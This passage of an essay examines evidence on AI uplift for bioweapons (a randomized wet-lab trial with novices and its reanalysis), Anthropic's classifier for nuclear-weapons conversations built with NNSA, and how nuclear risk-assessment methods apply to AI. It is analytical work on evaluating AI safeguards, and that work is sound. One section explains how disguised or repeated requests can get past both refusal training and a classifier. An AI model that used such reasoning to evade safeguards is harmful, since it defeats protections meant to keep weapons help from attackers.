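| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

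These results fit neither side's expectations well. Growing cells requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, skills that people usually learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet-only group grew cells without a mentor, and models appeared to help most with this task. The models did worst on DNA assembly, where much of the difficulty is analysing sequences on a computer. They often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

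The results supported the sceptics' prediction about unnoticed errors more than the idea that the need for hands-on skill would stop beginners, at least for growing cells. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Watching a video of someone doing a task is closer to an apprenticeship than reading about it, and anyone with an internet connection can do it.

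### Why no significant difference is not no effect

The success rate with models divided by the rate without them, or risk ratio, was 0.79 for the main result (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are compatible with models having cut the success rate to about a quarter or having multiplied it by more than two and a half. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.759).

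Hong and colleagues expected 18.8 percent of the internet-only group and 40.4 percent of the model group to finish the core tasks. About 75 people in each group would have given them a 90 percent chance of detecting such a difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder than they had thought, and far fewer people finished them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that specialists and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts) had also expected more people to succeed.

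A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. The internet-only group had 5 successes and 71 failures, a success rate of 6.6 percent. Using that rate, Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had about 36 percent power to detect an odds ratio of 2, meaning a doubling of the ratio of successes to failures. If models had raised the success rate that much, to about 12 percent, the trial would probably have missed the effect. Power was 73 percent for an odds ratio of 3, which would have raised the rate to about 17 percent. The model group would have needed about 13 successes for the difference to be statistically significant.

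The cell-growing task had enough successes to be more informative. Overall, 53 of 77 people succeeded with models and 42 of 76 without (p = 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80 percent succeeded with models and 62 percent without, a statistically significant difference. People with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average. These results call for some caution because people who keep attending may differ from those who drop out, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks. OpenAI had made such a correction in its 2024 planning study, which annoyed its critics. Active Site said it left the correction out because each task tests a separate skill. It also used one-sided tests, which check only for a benefit from models and produce smaller p-values when there is one.

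Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and individual ability. They estimated that AI assistance multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence.) The estimated probability that AI assistance helps at all was about 85 percent. This is the trial's most useful number, but it is a post-hoc estimate, planned only after the researchers had seen the results, and it concerns single tasks instead of the whole sequence.

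People with models also got further through the tasks. A larger share of the model group succeeded at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a person who never starts a task also fails every later step, so an early lead carries over into the later results. Still, the trial as a whole fits a modest benefit from the models of mid-2025 better than no benefit.

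The trial counts against a very large effect. An essay by a member of the trial team, published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives a 15-percentage-point rise as an example of the larger uplift a future trial might find. In this trial, such a rise would have taken the success rate to about 22 percent, more than three times the internet-only rate and outside the confidence interval. The trial's result was also far below the fourfold gains that Zhang and colleagues measured when novices used similar models on computer-based tasks.

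### Rules from medicine and a board with a veto

Most of the trial's rules came from clinical research, and biosecurity specialists and AI safety researchers had both worked without many of them. Hong and colleagues registered their design publicly before the participants began, and their analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group. An ethics board approved the protocol. The statistician assigned participants to groups using a public source of random numbers, so that outsiders could check that nobody had interfered. Only two staff members, who carried samples to the people measuring them, knew which group each participant was in.

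Participants inevitably knew whether they were using AI, and the researchers changed some of the rules after the trial began. On the second day they relaxed the condition for moving on from the first task because so many people were failing it. After the laboratory work ended, they lowered the standard for the virus task to match what staff could achieve. They made this change before learning who had been in which group, so they could not have made it to favour one side.

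The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, funded the trial together with the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped design or run it. The companies therefore had ties to an experiment on their own products, although Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over its design or conduct.

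A ten-member advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts advised on the trial's design, considered whether publishing the results would be dangerous, and gave permission to publish. A medical trial would not normally need such permission, but in biosecurity it is a familiar precaution against information hazards. Two funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the board, which gave them a minority say in whether the results were published.

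The board included a Kathleen Vogel. Hong and colleagues give no affiliations, but she is presumably the scholar who studied the poliovirus laboratory. Luca Righetti, the METR researcher who was the trial's other senior author, also hosts the podcast on which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, another sceptic, explained her views. Neither link means that a sceptic has joined AI safety. In an article on AI and biological threats, Vogel attributes the main fears to officials and other experts without adopting them as her own. Instead, the sceptics seem to have influenced people close to the AI safety network, who accepted their point that performance at the bench is what matters and spent more than a year arranging to measure it.

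They also published a result that contradicted their expectation of a large effect, which suggests that they took the imported rules seriously. The companies probably did not mind the finding that their models gave no significant help. METR says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat.

### What went wrong with the DNA task

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with models. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) looks closely at the DNA assembly task. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable method for joining them. This part needed no manual skill, and a good model should have been able to help.

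Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, 56 requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. Many had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what each person had used in the last attempt and found that 27 had used the wrong pieces, and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. In the original analysis the models had seemed to help, and the natural conclusion was that about four-fifths of the people who requested the right materials had failed because they could not do the laboratory work.

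In the model group, 17 people never requested materials, 31 made an attempt that could not have worked, 17 had a workable plan but failed to carry it out, and 12 succeeded. Of the 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench, then, 41 percent did. Bad decisions stopped nearly twice as many people as bad laboratory work did. Since the transcripts contain much wrong advice from models, Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They link the term to an earlier SecureBio essay, *The myth of the tacit knowledge barrier*.

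The figure of 41 percent is probably too high for beginners in general. People who chose correctly may well have been more able or careful, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have failed at the bench anyway. The models also weren't essential, because slightly more people completed this task with only the internet. SecureBio has a stake in the question, since its written tests look more useful if models' mistakes explain the disappointing laboratory result. Its staff were also involved in the trial. Jon Sanders, the fourth author of the reanalysis, had helped with the original study, and Jasper Götting, who led the work on SecureBio's virology test, sat on the blinded committee that decided which participants had attended enough to count as having followed the protocol.

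Even so, the recount is persuasive on the narrow point because it counts what people used rather than what they requested. Its most important implication is about newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and cope better with badly written questions. If wrong advice was a large part of the problem, a new trial with these models should find more uplift, but nobody appears to have published one. The evidence that 2026 models give better advice comes from asking them questions, and researchers ran the original trial because good answers do not necessarily lead to good laboratory work.

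### The sceptics' reply

The sceptics' best answer is Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's earlier argument that people without knowledge of a field cannot judge what a model tells them. On this reading, the 31 failed plans support her, since an experienced biologist would have caught many of the errors. But this expertise matters less as models make fewer mistakes, because users do not need to check a model that is nearly always right.

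Her stronger point is that the trial left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Active Site let participants treat the tasks as separate challenges and supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials. An attacker would have to obtain these, adapt instructions to whatever was available, combine the stages and avoid discovery. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that releasing a deadly agent takes more than getting genetic material into cells. Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that the virus in the trial was simpler to make than influenza and that the participants did not have to spread anything.

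Olvera also argues that if a plan has seven steps and each has a 50 percent chance of working, the whole plan has a chance of less than 1 percent (0.5⁷), so help with a few steps changes little. But if a model raised the chance at every step from 50 to 70 percent, the chance of completing all seven would rise about tenfold, to 8 percent. A modest effect at each step is therefore less reassuring than it looks, unless there are some steps that no advice can help with.

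The multiplication also assumes that success at one step is independent of success at another. In the trial, 14 people in the internet-only group completed the DNA task and nine completed the virus task. If the two were unrelated, we would expect one or two people to have completed both, but at least five did. The numbers are small, but it makes sense that some people are better at laboratory work. An average over all beginners understates what the most capable of them can do, and a group planning an attack might recruit for ability.

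METR gives other reasons why trials like this could underestimate the danger. Participants had only four hours' training in using language models, and 40 percent of those with models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of one's cells is an obvious way to get help. Better tools may also appear in the months after a model's release. However, Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so practice might have helped less than expected. An attacker might be more determined than a student earning an hourly wage and a completion bonus, but would not have the free laboratory.

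### Whether novices are the right people to study

Active Site chose novices partly because they are easier to study: they all start with almost no relevant experience, and a researcher can find 150 of them around Boston. The objection is that the people most able to misuse a model already know some biology. They know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they will benefit from a new model before beginners do. A company that adds safeguards only when novices start to succeed may therefore be acting long after the danger began.

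Past attacks give some support to this objection to studying novices. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, and the US authorities attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a senior researcher at the army's biodefence laboratory. The main argument for studying novices is that people with no training in biology vastly outnumber those who have it. Even a small increase in what novices can do would therefore enlarge the pool of possible attackers more than a large increase in what a few thousand virologists can do. Which group matters more depends on how their success rates differ, and the trial measured only the novices' rate.

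Although Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has doubts about AI, she agrees that people's starting level of expertise is critical. In the interview with Hear This Idea, she said that a terrorist group with no knowledge of biology might never succeed, that a civilian biologist would have less to learn, and that a former weapons scientist might recover old skills even sooner. Her view and the objection to novice trials both support an experiment with people who have some relevant training but lack a particular skill.

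Such an experiment would be harder to run. Two experts may have spent 20 years on different things, so random groups would need to be large, or each person would have to work both with and without a model on different tasks of similar difficulty. Researchers would also need to decide what counts as success on a problem nobody has solved, and METR warns that such work needs closer oversight because the results could be dangerous. Active Site has named doctoral students as a possible next group.

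Laboratory trials also struggle to keep pace with new models. Four frontier models came out while the participants were in the laboratory, and the results appeared six months after they had left. METR proposes running trials about twice a year to check the quicker written tests, which developers would keep using for each new model. This assumes a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which it cannot do once it has released the model for download. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also wants better evidence, but she proposes that public bodies such as the US National Academies of Sciences or the National Institutes of Health work with scientists who already use AI, and study where it helps them and where they get stuck.

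## US nuclear weapons experts and Anthropic's nuclear classifier

Active Site could publish its design and results, but specialists who test AI models for help with nuclear weapons can publish very little. In the United States, the people best placed to do this testing work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, or for the national laboratories that design them. NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had built a classifier with NNSA and the laboratories to identify conversations about developing nuclear weapons.

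Anthropic first disclosed the testing in November 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, NNSA tested Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, and believed that no leading model had been used in a Top Secret environment before. In such an environment, testers can ask questions that they couldn't type into the public version because the questions themselves would reveal secrets.

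The testers wanted to know whether someone could misuse Claude to develop a weapon. Anthropic did not disclose what they found, but told Axios that it planned to share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations, which could then run their own tests.

NNSA's staff remained government employees throughout, and their interest in AI's nuclear risks came from their existing jobs. Wendin Smith, who was responsible for the agency's counterterrorism and counterproliferation work, told Axios that there was a national security imperative to test whether AI produces outputs that pose nuclear or radiological risks. That view doesn't depend on any belief about whether AI might one day escape human control. The pilot was already six months old when President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies, in October 2024, to test AI in classified settings. Anthropic also had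 commercial reasons to want a model on classified government computers. The week before it disclosed the pilot, it had announced a partnership to supply Claude to US intelligence agencies.

### How the two sides built the classifier

After a year of testing, NNSA and Anthropic began working on a safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA used what it had learned from red-teaming to write a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a conversation about developing a weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff see it, and Anthropic then turned it into a classifier.

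Checking the classifier was difficult because NNSA had to keep some of its knowledge classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. They used invented conversations instead. NNSA provided example prompts, from which Anthropic generated hundreds of others, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, NNSA checked whether the scores matched the intended labels, and Anthropic made changes before they repeated the process.

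This procedure tests whether the classifier applies NNSA's list as NNSA would, but not whether the list is complete, because the same experts supplied both the list and the example prompts. Anthropic is poorly placed to notice a gap, since NNSA may have left items out because they are secret. NNSA has to rely on Anthropic's account of how the classifier performs on real users.

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts to train and test the classifier. A classifier usually does better on examples its developers have already used to improve it, so the fairest test uses prompts they have set aside. Anthropic does not say whether its published figures come from prompts it had set aside.

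### What the 96 percent figure covers

In the preliminary test, the classifier detected 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and did not flag any harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. Axios first reported that the classifier had mislabelled 5.2 percent of harmless conversations as harmful, then corrected the article to say that it had mislabelled 5.2 percent of harmful conversations as harmless.

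Anthropic's figures also imply what share of the test prompts was harmful. If the classifier's only errors were missing 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts, its overall error rate of 3.8 percent means that about 73 percent of all prompts were harmful (0.038 / 0.052). In a set of 300 prompts, roughly 220 would have been harmful and 80 harmless.

Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless conversations would have about a 45 percent chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them (0.99⁸⁰), and one that wrongly flagged 3.7 percent would have about a 5 percent chance. The calculation also assumes that real conversations resemble the invented ones, but Anthropic found real traffic "more complex and surprising".

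Even a small false-alarm rate matters because almost everyone who talks to Claude about nuclear subjects is harmless. In a hypothetical example, people have 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects, 10 of them concerning, and the classifier detects 95 percent of the concerning ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest.

| Illustration | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning conversations | 9 or 10 | 0 or 1 | 10 |
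| Harmless conversations | about 1,000 | about 98,990 | 99,990 |

Fewer than one in 100 of the flagged conversations is concerning. But if Anthropic ran the same classifier on 220 harmful and 80 harmless test prompts, it would flag about 209 of the harmful ones and perhaps one of the harmless ones, so nearly every flag would be right. The classifier is equally good in both cases, but the base rate, the share of conversations that are concerning, is nearly three-quarters in the test and one in 10,000 in the illustration.

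Overall accuracy is a particularly poor way to judge a classifier when the base rate is low. The classifier in the illustration is right 99 percent of the time, but a program that never flagged anything would catch nobody and still be right 99.99 percent of the time.

A thousand false alarms may be tolerable if each flag only sends the conversation for a second check, since most of the people flagged would never notice. If each flag ended the conversation, the classifier would obstruct a thousand students, engineers and journalists to stop nine or ten people. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) reported that the classifier could block conversations, but Anthropic's technical post describes an experimental system that monitors a percentage of Claude's traffic.

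Anthropic has a second check, which reviews several flagged conversations together. When events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about the news, and the second check correctly identified them as harmless. In the earlier illustration, a second check that kept 95 percent of the concerning conversations and wrongly kept 5 percent of the harmless ones would leave about nine concerning conversations and 50 harmless ones, which one person could read in a day or two. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* applies the same idea to another system, whose first stage can produce more false alarms because a more accurate second stage reviews whatever it flags.

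Anthropic says that the classifier works well on real conversations, but has not published how many it flagged or what share of those turned out to be concerning. The company's one example of a success involves its own red-teamers, who were deliberately entering concerning prompts and did not know that the classifier was running. This shows that the classifier can catch such prompts in live traffic, but someone trying to hide their intent would presumably write less obvious ones.

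### Objections from outside experts

In October 2025, Matthew Gault of WIRED asked outside experts about the project. The most critical was Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in nuclear safety and the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. She argued that if a model had never learned from sensitive nuclear material, failing to get dangerous answers from it would show only that it lacked the knowledge, not that NNSA's questions were thorough. She thought a classifier based on an inconclusive test and common nuclear knowledge would fall well short of a real safeguard.

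Khlaaf's argument is strong against treating the tests as reassurance about future models, which may know more. It is weaker as a criticism of testing the current model, because a finding that Claude knows too little to help today would still be useful. Khlaaf also assumes that NNSA found little of concern, but its findings are secret.

In the 1960s, the laboratory at Livermore in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources, and they produced a design that weapons experts considered credible. A model that helped people connect public facts might therefore be dangerous even if it contained no secrets. However, the physicists had no plutonium or enriched uranium to build a bomb with.

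Anthropic replied to WIRED that much of its safety work involves building systems before risks arise, and that the classifier was one example. That is a reasonable defence of building a filter before anyone has shown a danger. But the classifier's indicators came from tests on models from 2024 and early 2025, and a more capable model might help with nuclear weapons in ways that nobody looked for. NNSA would have to keep testing new models and revising the list of indicators.

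Khlaaf also questioned whether largely unregulated companies should have access to such sensitive information. Anthropic says NNSA limited this risk by writing a list that it was allowed to share. This precaution probably meant that the classifier was built with less information than it could have been, so addressing this objection more fully would strengthen her first one.

Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists, a group founded by scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb, was more sympathetic. He was not very worried about current models in most cases, but thought caution was sensible because nobody knows what models will be able to do in five years. He complained that secrecy made it hard to judge how much the classifier achieved, and wanted Anthropic to explain in more detail which risk it had in mind.

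Part of the disagreement is over the word "safeguards", which already has a meaning in the nuclear field. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) defines safeguards as measures meant to deter the spread of weapons by detecting the misuse of nuclear material or technology early. Inspectors can compare a declared quantity of uranium with what they measure, while a classifier analyzes only what somebody typed, and that person may be unable to act on the answer. This complaint is part of Khlaaf's wider argument that AI companies use the language of safety engineering without its methods. But Anthropic could drop the word and keep the classifier, which might still be worth having as a source of tips for investigators.

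### What secrecy does to outside checking

Biologists keep secrets too, but mostly by choice. OpenAI kept the tasks in its 2024 study secret, but a biologist who distrusted the study could have written her own. A physicist without a security clearance cannot write tasks that cover the classified parts of weapon design.

Almost all public knowledge of the partnership comes from Anthropic. The company reports that NNSA validated the classifier's scores, but readers cannot see how many experts took part, how often they disagreed or what they thought of the prompts. NNSA's specialists should be valuable witnesses because their careers don't depend on AI safety's funders or forums, but much of that value is lost when the company whose product they tested describes their conclusions for them.

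NNSA could probably publish more about its tests without revealing classified information, including the number of testers, the hours they spent and whether they compared Claude with what a person could find in open literature. Unless NNSA discloses whether it made that comparison, outsiders cannot tell whether the tests measured uplift. RAND published such details about its biological planning study while withholding the dangerous parts. NNSA might have better reasons to withhold its verdict, since announcing that one company's model gives unusually good answers would tell an attacker which model to use.

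Other people with security clearances could check the work without publishing it. A laboratory that had not taken part could test the classifier with its own prompts, and the interagency taskforce that tests AI models for the US government might be well placed to arrange this. Ministers in other countries and ordinary customers would still have to trust the checkers, but at least the assurance would come from someone other than Anthropic and its partner.

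The secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether NNSA's specialists have joined the AI safety network. They worked with Anthropic for more than a year, but most have said nothing in public. A week after announcing the classifier, Anthropic set up a national security advisory council that included former leaders of the Department of Energy. According to Anthropic (2025), the council's task was to help the United States and its allies keep their technological advantage. That aim is familiar in the weapons laboratories, but some AI safety researchers would consider a race for advantage part of the problem.

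### The partnership in 2026

In February 2026, a dispute unrelated to the classifier created problems for the partnership. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its rules against mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. On 27 February, the administration ordered every US agency to stop using the company's technology, according to AP's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk a week later, which could force other government contractors to drop Claude.

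An NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). Agencies had been ordered to phase out the technology within six months. The order affected much more than the tests, because Claude was available to staff across the Livermore laboratory, according to *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (Axios, 2026).

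Neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have announced the result of the review or whether the testing has continued. Some classified work with Anthropic continued after the order. In June, a US official told AP that the company and intelligence agencies had used its Mythos model to look for weaknesses in secure government computers (*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). But the same month, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that parts of the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic spying, had lost access to a newer version. Neither report shows what happened at NNSA, whose job had been to test the model rather than use it.

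NNSA has been preparing to use more commercial AI. At the end of June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system for secret nuclear weapons data, built with Amazon Web Services. Brandon Williams, the agency's head, said in FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* that the government could "no longer set the pace" in AI and had to keep up with industry. The system might make it easier to test other companies' models on secret questions, but FedScoop mentions no plan to do so.

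Anthropic's more recent safety documents give nuclear risk less prominence. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, still had a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The catastrophic-risk summaries in the cards for Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September cover chemical and biological weapons and AI autonomy, but have no nuclear item. This may only reflect a change in how the company organises its assessments. Anthropic can presumably keep running the classifier without NNSA, although it would have trouble keeping the indicators up to date.

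No other developer appears to have said publicly that it has adopted the classifier. Anthropic had promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement it. If they have not done so, a person whom Claude's classifier catches can try another model.

OpenAI has also worked with the weapons laboratories. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* describes a January 2025 agreement to give about 15,000 laboratory scientists access to OpenAI's models for research, including work on reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear weapons and materials. OpenAI researchers with security clearances were to review some of these uses and advise the scientists on AI safety, whereas in Anthropic's partnership the nuclear experts examined the company's model.

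## Nuclear safety engineers as critics of AI risk assessment

Nuclear safety engineers try to prevent reactor accidents, which is a different job from keeping weapons knowledge away from people who want a bomb. They worry about problems such as a stuck pump or a misread gauge, and they publish most of their methods so that regulators and other engineers can check them. Anyone can therefore use these methods without a security clearance, and AI safety researchers have begun to do so. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, describes the papers that draw on nuclear power regulation as a relatively new and quite optimistic group. Heidy Khlaaf, a nuclear safety specialist, is less optimistic and accuses AI companies of borrowing her field's language without its methods.

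### How reactor engineers decide what is safe enough

Reactor engineers practise defence in depth. They put several independent layers of protection between a fault and the public, so that if one fails, the others still hold. These layers include the metal casing around the fuel, the steel pressure vessel and the concrete containment building. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), the industry checks them with both probabilistic analysis and deterministic analysis, in which engineers show that a plant would survive a fixed list of accidents.

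A probability helps with this decision only if someone has said how much risk is tolerable. Khlaaf and Myers West recount in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the wartime atomic bomb and later on commercial nuclear power, suggested an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people. He thought people already accepted roughly that much risk in everyday life. Engineers usually add that an operator who has met the limit must keep reducing the risk until further reductions are not reasonably practicable.

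The operator sets out its reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers start the case while designing a plant and revise it until the plant closes.

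Many of the numbers come from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which the 1975 American Reactor Safety Study was the first to apply systematically. Engineers begin with an initiating event, such as the loss of outside electricity, and follow it forward through an event tree, which branches wherever a barrier may hold or fail. For each barrier, they work backwards through a fault tree to the broken valves and human mistakes that could make it fail. They then multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the chance that each barrier fails.

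Suppose a dangerous event happens once in 100 years on average, the first barrier fails one time in 10, and the second fails one time in 100. In the second row of the table, the second barrier fails half the time when the first has failed.

| Illustration | Events a year | First barrier fails | Second barrier fails if the first has | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent barriers | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 (one in 100,000 years) |
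| Linked barriers | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0005 (one in 2,000 years) |

The link between the barriers makes an accident 50 times more likely. Engineers could miss it if they tested the second barrier only while the first was working, because they could still find that the second failed one time in 100. Real plants have such links. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power, and the tsunami it caused flooded the backup generators.

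The assumption that barriers fail independently is even harder to justify against an attacker, who, unlike an earthquake, looks for the weakest barrier. For example, a person who wants a model's help with a weapon may have to get past its training to refuse and then past a classifier. Anyone who gets past the first is probably more skilled or persistent than the average user, so the classifier is more likely to fail than its overall failure rate suggests. The same disguised request may also fool both, especially if the developer trained them on similar examples. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If a barrier stops 99 percent of attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts gets through is about 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), unless the developer notices the failed attempts and closes the account.

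### Khlaaf and Myers West on who sets the threshold

Khlaaf came to AI from work on safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill people or do serious damage. In 2022, she and four OpenAI researchers published a method for analysing the hazards of models that write code. The following year she wrote a report on AI risk assessment for the security company Trail of Bits, and an article for TIME on regulating AI like nuclear energy. She had therefore worked with a leading developer before she and Sarah Myers West, her colleague at the AI Now Institute, criticised how developers assess risk. Unlike NNSA's specialists, they can publish their criticism freely, but an institute known for criticising the AI industry has its own reasons to find fault.

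Khlaaf and Myers West start from Starr's view that in a democracy, technologists should only measure risk, and representatives of the public should decide how much of it to accept. Starr regarded experts taking over that decision as a sign of an autocratic society. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations now both measure risk and decide how much is acceptable.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that developers have put capability thresholds where a publicly agreed limit on harm should be. A capability threshold does not specify the probability that anybody will be hurt or how many deaths would be too many, so an engineer cannot use it to work out how strong a safeguard needs to be. In safety engineering, a protective function at the lowest standard "integrity level" may fail up to one in 10 times it is needed, and one at the highest level no more than one in 10,000.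 The AI frameworks they criticise contain no comparable figures.

They call the substitution "safety revisionism" and give examples of terms that have changed meaning. Google DeepMind's safety framework used a safety case to help set a target for how well safeguards should resist attack. An engineer would derive the target from the tolerable risk and then use the safety case to show that the system meets it. In computer security, a red team stages an attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it, while AI developers use the term to mean probing a model for harmful answers.

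The change matters because the old words imply that somebody has met the old standards. A military official who hears that a model has a safety case may approve it for selecting targets, although nobody has shown how often it fails at that job. Khlaaf and Myers West compare general tests of AI models to an imaginary certificate for every kind of vehicle. Aviation regulators instead approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements.

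This part of the argument is convincing for military systems, where the model has a definite job and officials can define failure. It is weaker for the biological tests that SecureBio and others run. A model that gives a terrorist correct laboratory advice has not malfunctioned, and its developer cannot specify every setting in which people will use it. Khlaaf and Myers West say such misuse is not a failure mode in the traditional sense. That is a good reason not to call a virology score a safety assessment, but somebody still has to decide whether to release the model, and the score is relevant.

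The nuclear precedent also supports Khlaaf and Myers West's argument less clearly than they suggest. Starr was a technologist when he proposed a limit, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not adopt safety goals for reactors until the 1980s, when commercial plants had been running for more than two decades. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that agreeing on a tolerable risk can take decades. Developers will release many models in that time, so provisional thresholds may be better than none.

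Their account of motives is the least persuasive part. They treat AI safety organisations and companies that want to beat China as one camp that uses fear of existential risk to speed up AI adoption. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did co-write one of the articles they cite, on keeping America's AI advantage. But many people who fear an existential catastrophe want companies to slow down, and the criticism of capability thresholds would be just as strong if everyone had good intentions.

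### Estimating risk without a record of failures

Some AI safety researchers have taken up the engineers' method on their own initiative and tried to supply what Khlaaf and Myers West say is missing. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, sets out a version of PRA with a spreadsheet for carrying it out.

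An assessor who uses the spreadsheet goes through a long list of a system's abilities, areas of knowledge and connections to the world, and asks how each could lead to harm. For each route to harm, the assessor estimates the probability of every step given the steps before it. In a simple case of misuse, the calculation is:

P(harm) = P(the model has the ability) × P(someone misuses it, if it has the ability) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

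Because each probability is conditional on the previous steps, the formula can handle linked barriers if the assessor knows how strong the links are. It also shows where other evidence belongs. SecureBio's virology test bears on the first term and Active Site's laboratory trial on the third, but neither measures how many people would try.

Reactor engineers can estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened by combining the failure rates of individual parts, which they know from records of, for example, thousands of valves opening or sticking. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network does not divide into such parts, and that its behaviour may change with further training or a new release. They compare assessing its risk to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report,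 identifies a related difficulty in classical PRA's assumption that analysts can specify in advance most of the ways a system might fail.

Wisakanto and colleagues respond by asking for rough estimates. Assessors choose from nine bands of likelihood, from more than one in 10 to less than one in a trillion, and from six levels of severity. They write down their assumptions, and when team members disagree, they compare their reasons and keep the highest estimate that still seems justified after discussion. The errors still accumulate across steps. If assessors can estimate the likelihood of each of three steps only to within a factor of 10, the product is uncertain by a factor of 1,000. A regulator could use so wide a range to enforce a limit like Starr's only if the top of the range fell below the limit.

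The spreadsheet's summary also reports only the highest risk level among the scenarios, whereas a reactor analyst would add up the frequencies of all the accident sequences. Ten separate scenarios, each with a one in 1,000 chance, together give a chance of about one in 100, but the summary would reflect only one in 1,000. A careful reader could notice this from a separate table that counts the scenarios.

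Such estimates are still useful for arguing about risk, because a critic can point to one step and say that its number is too low. That is difficult when a company has announced only that a model seems safe enough. But Wisakanto and colleagues admit that different assessors may arrive at different figures and that the results depend on the assessors' honesty and incentives. When they published the method, they were still running the first user tests of the spreadsheet.

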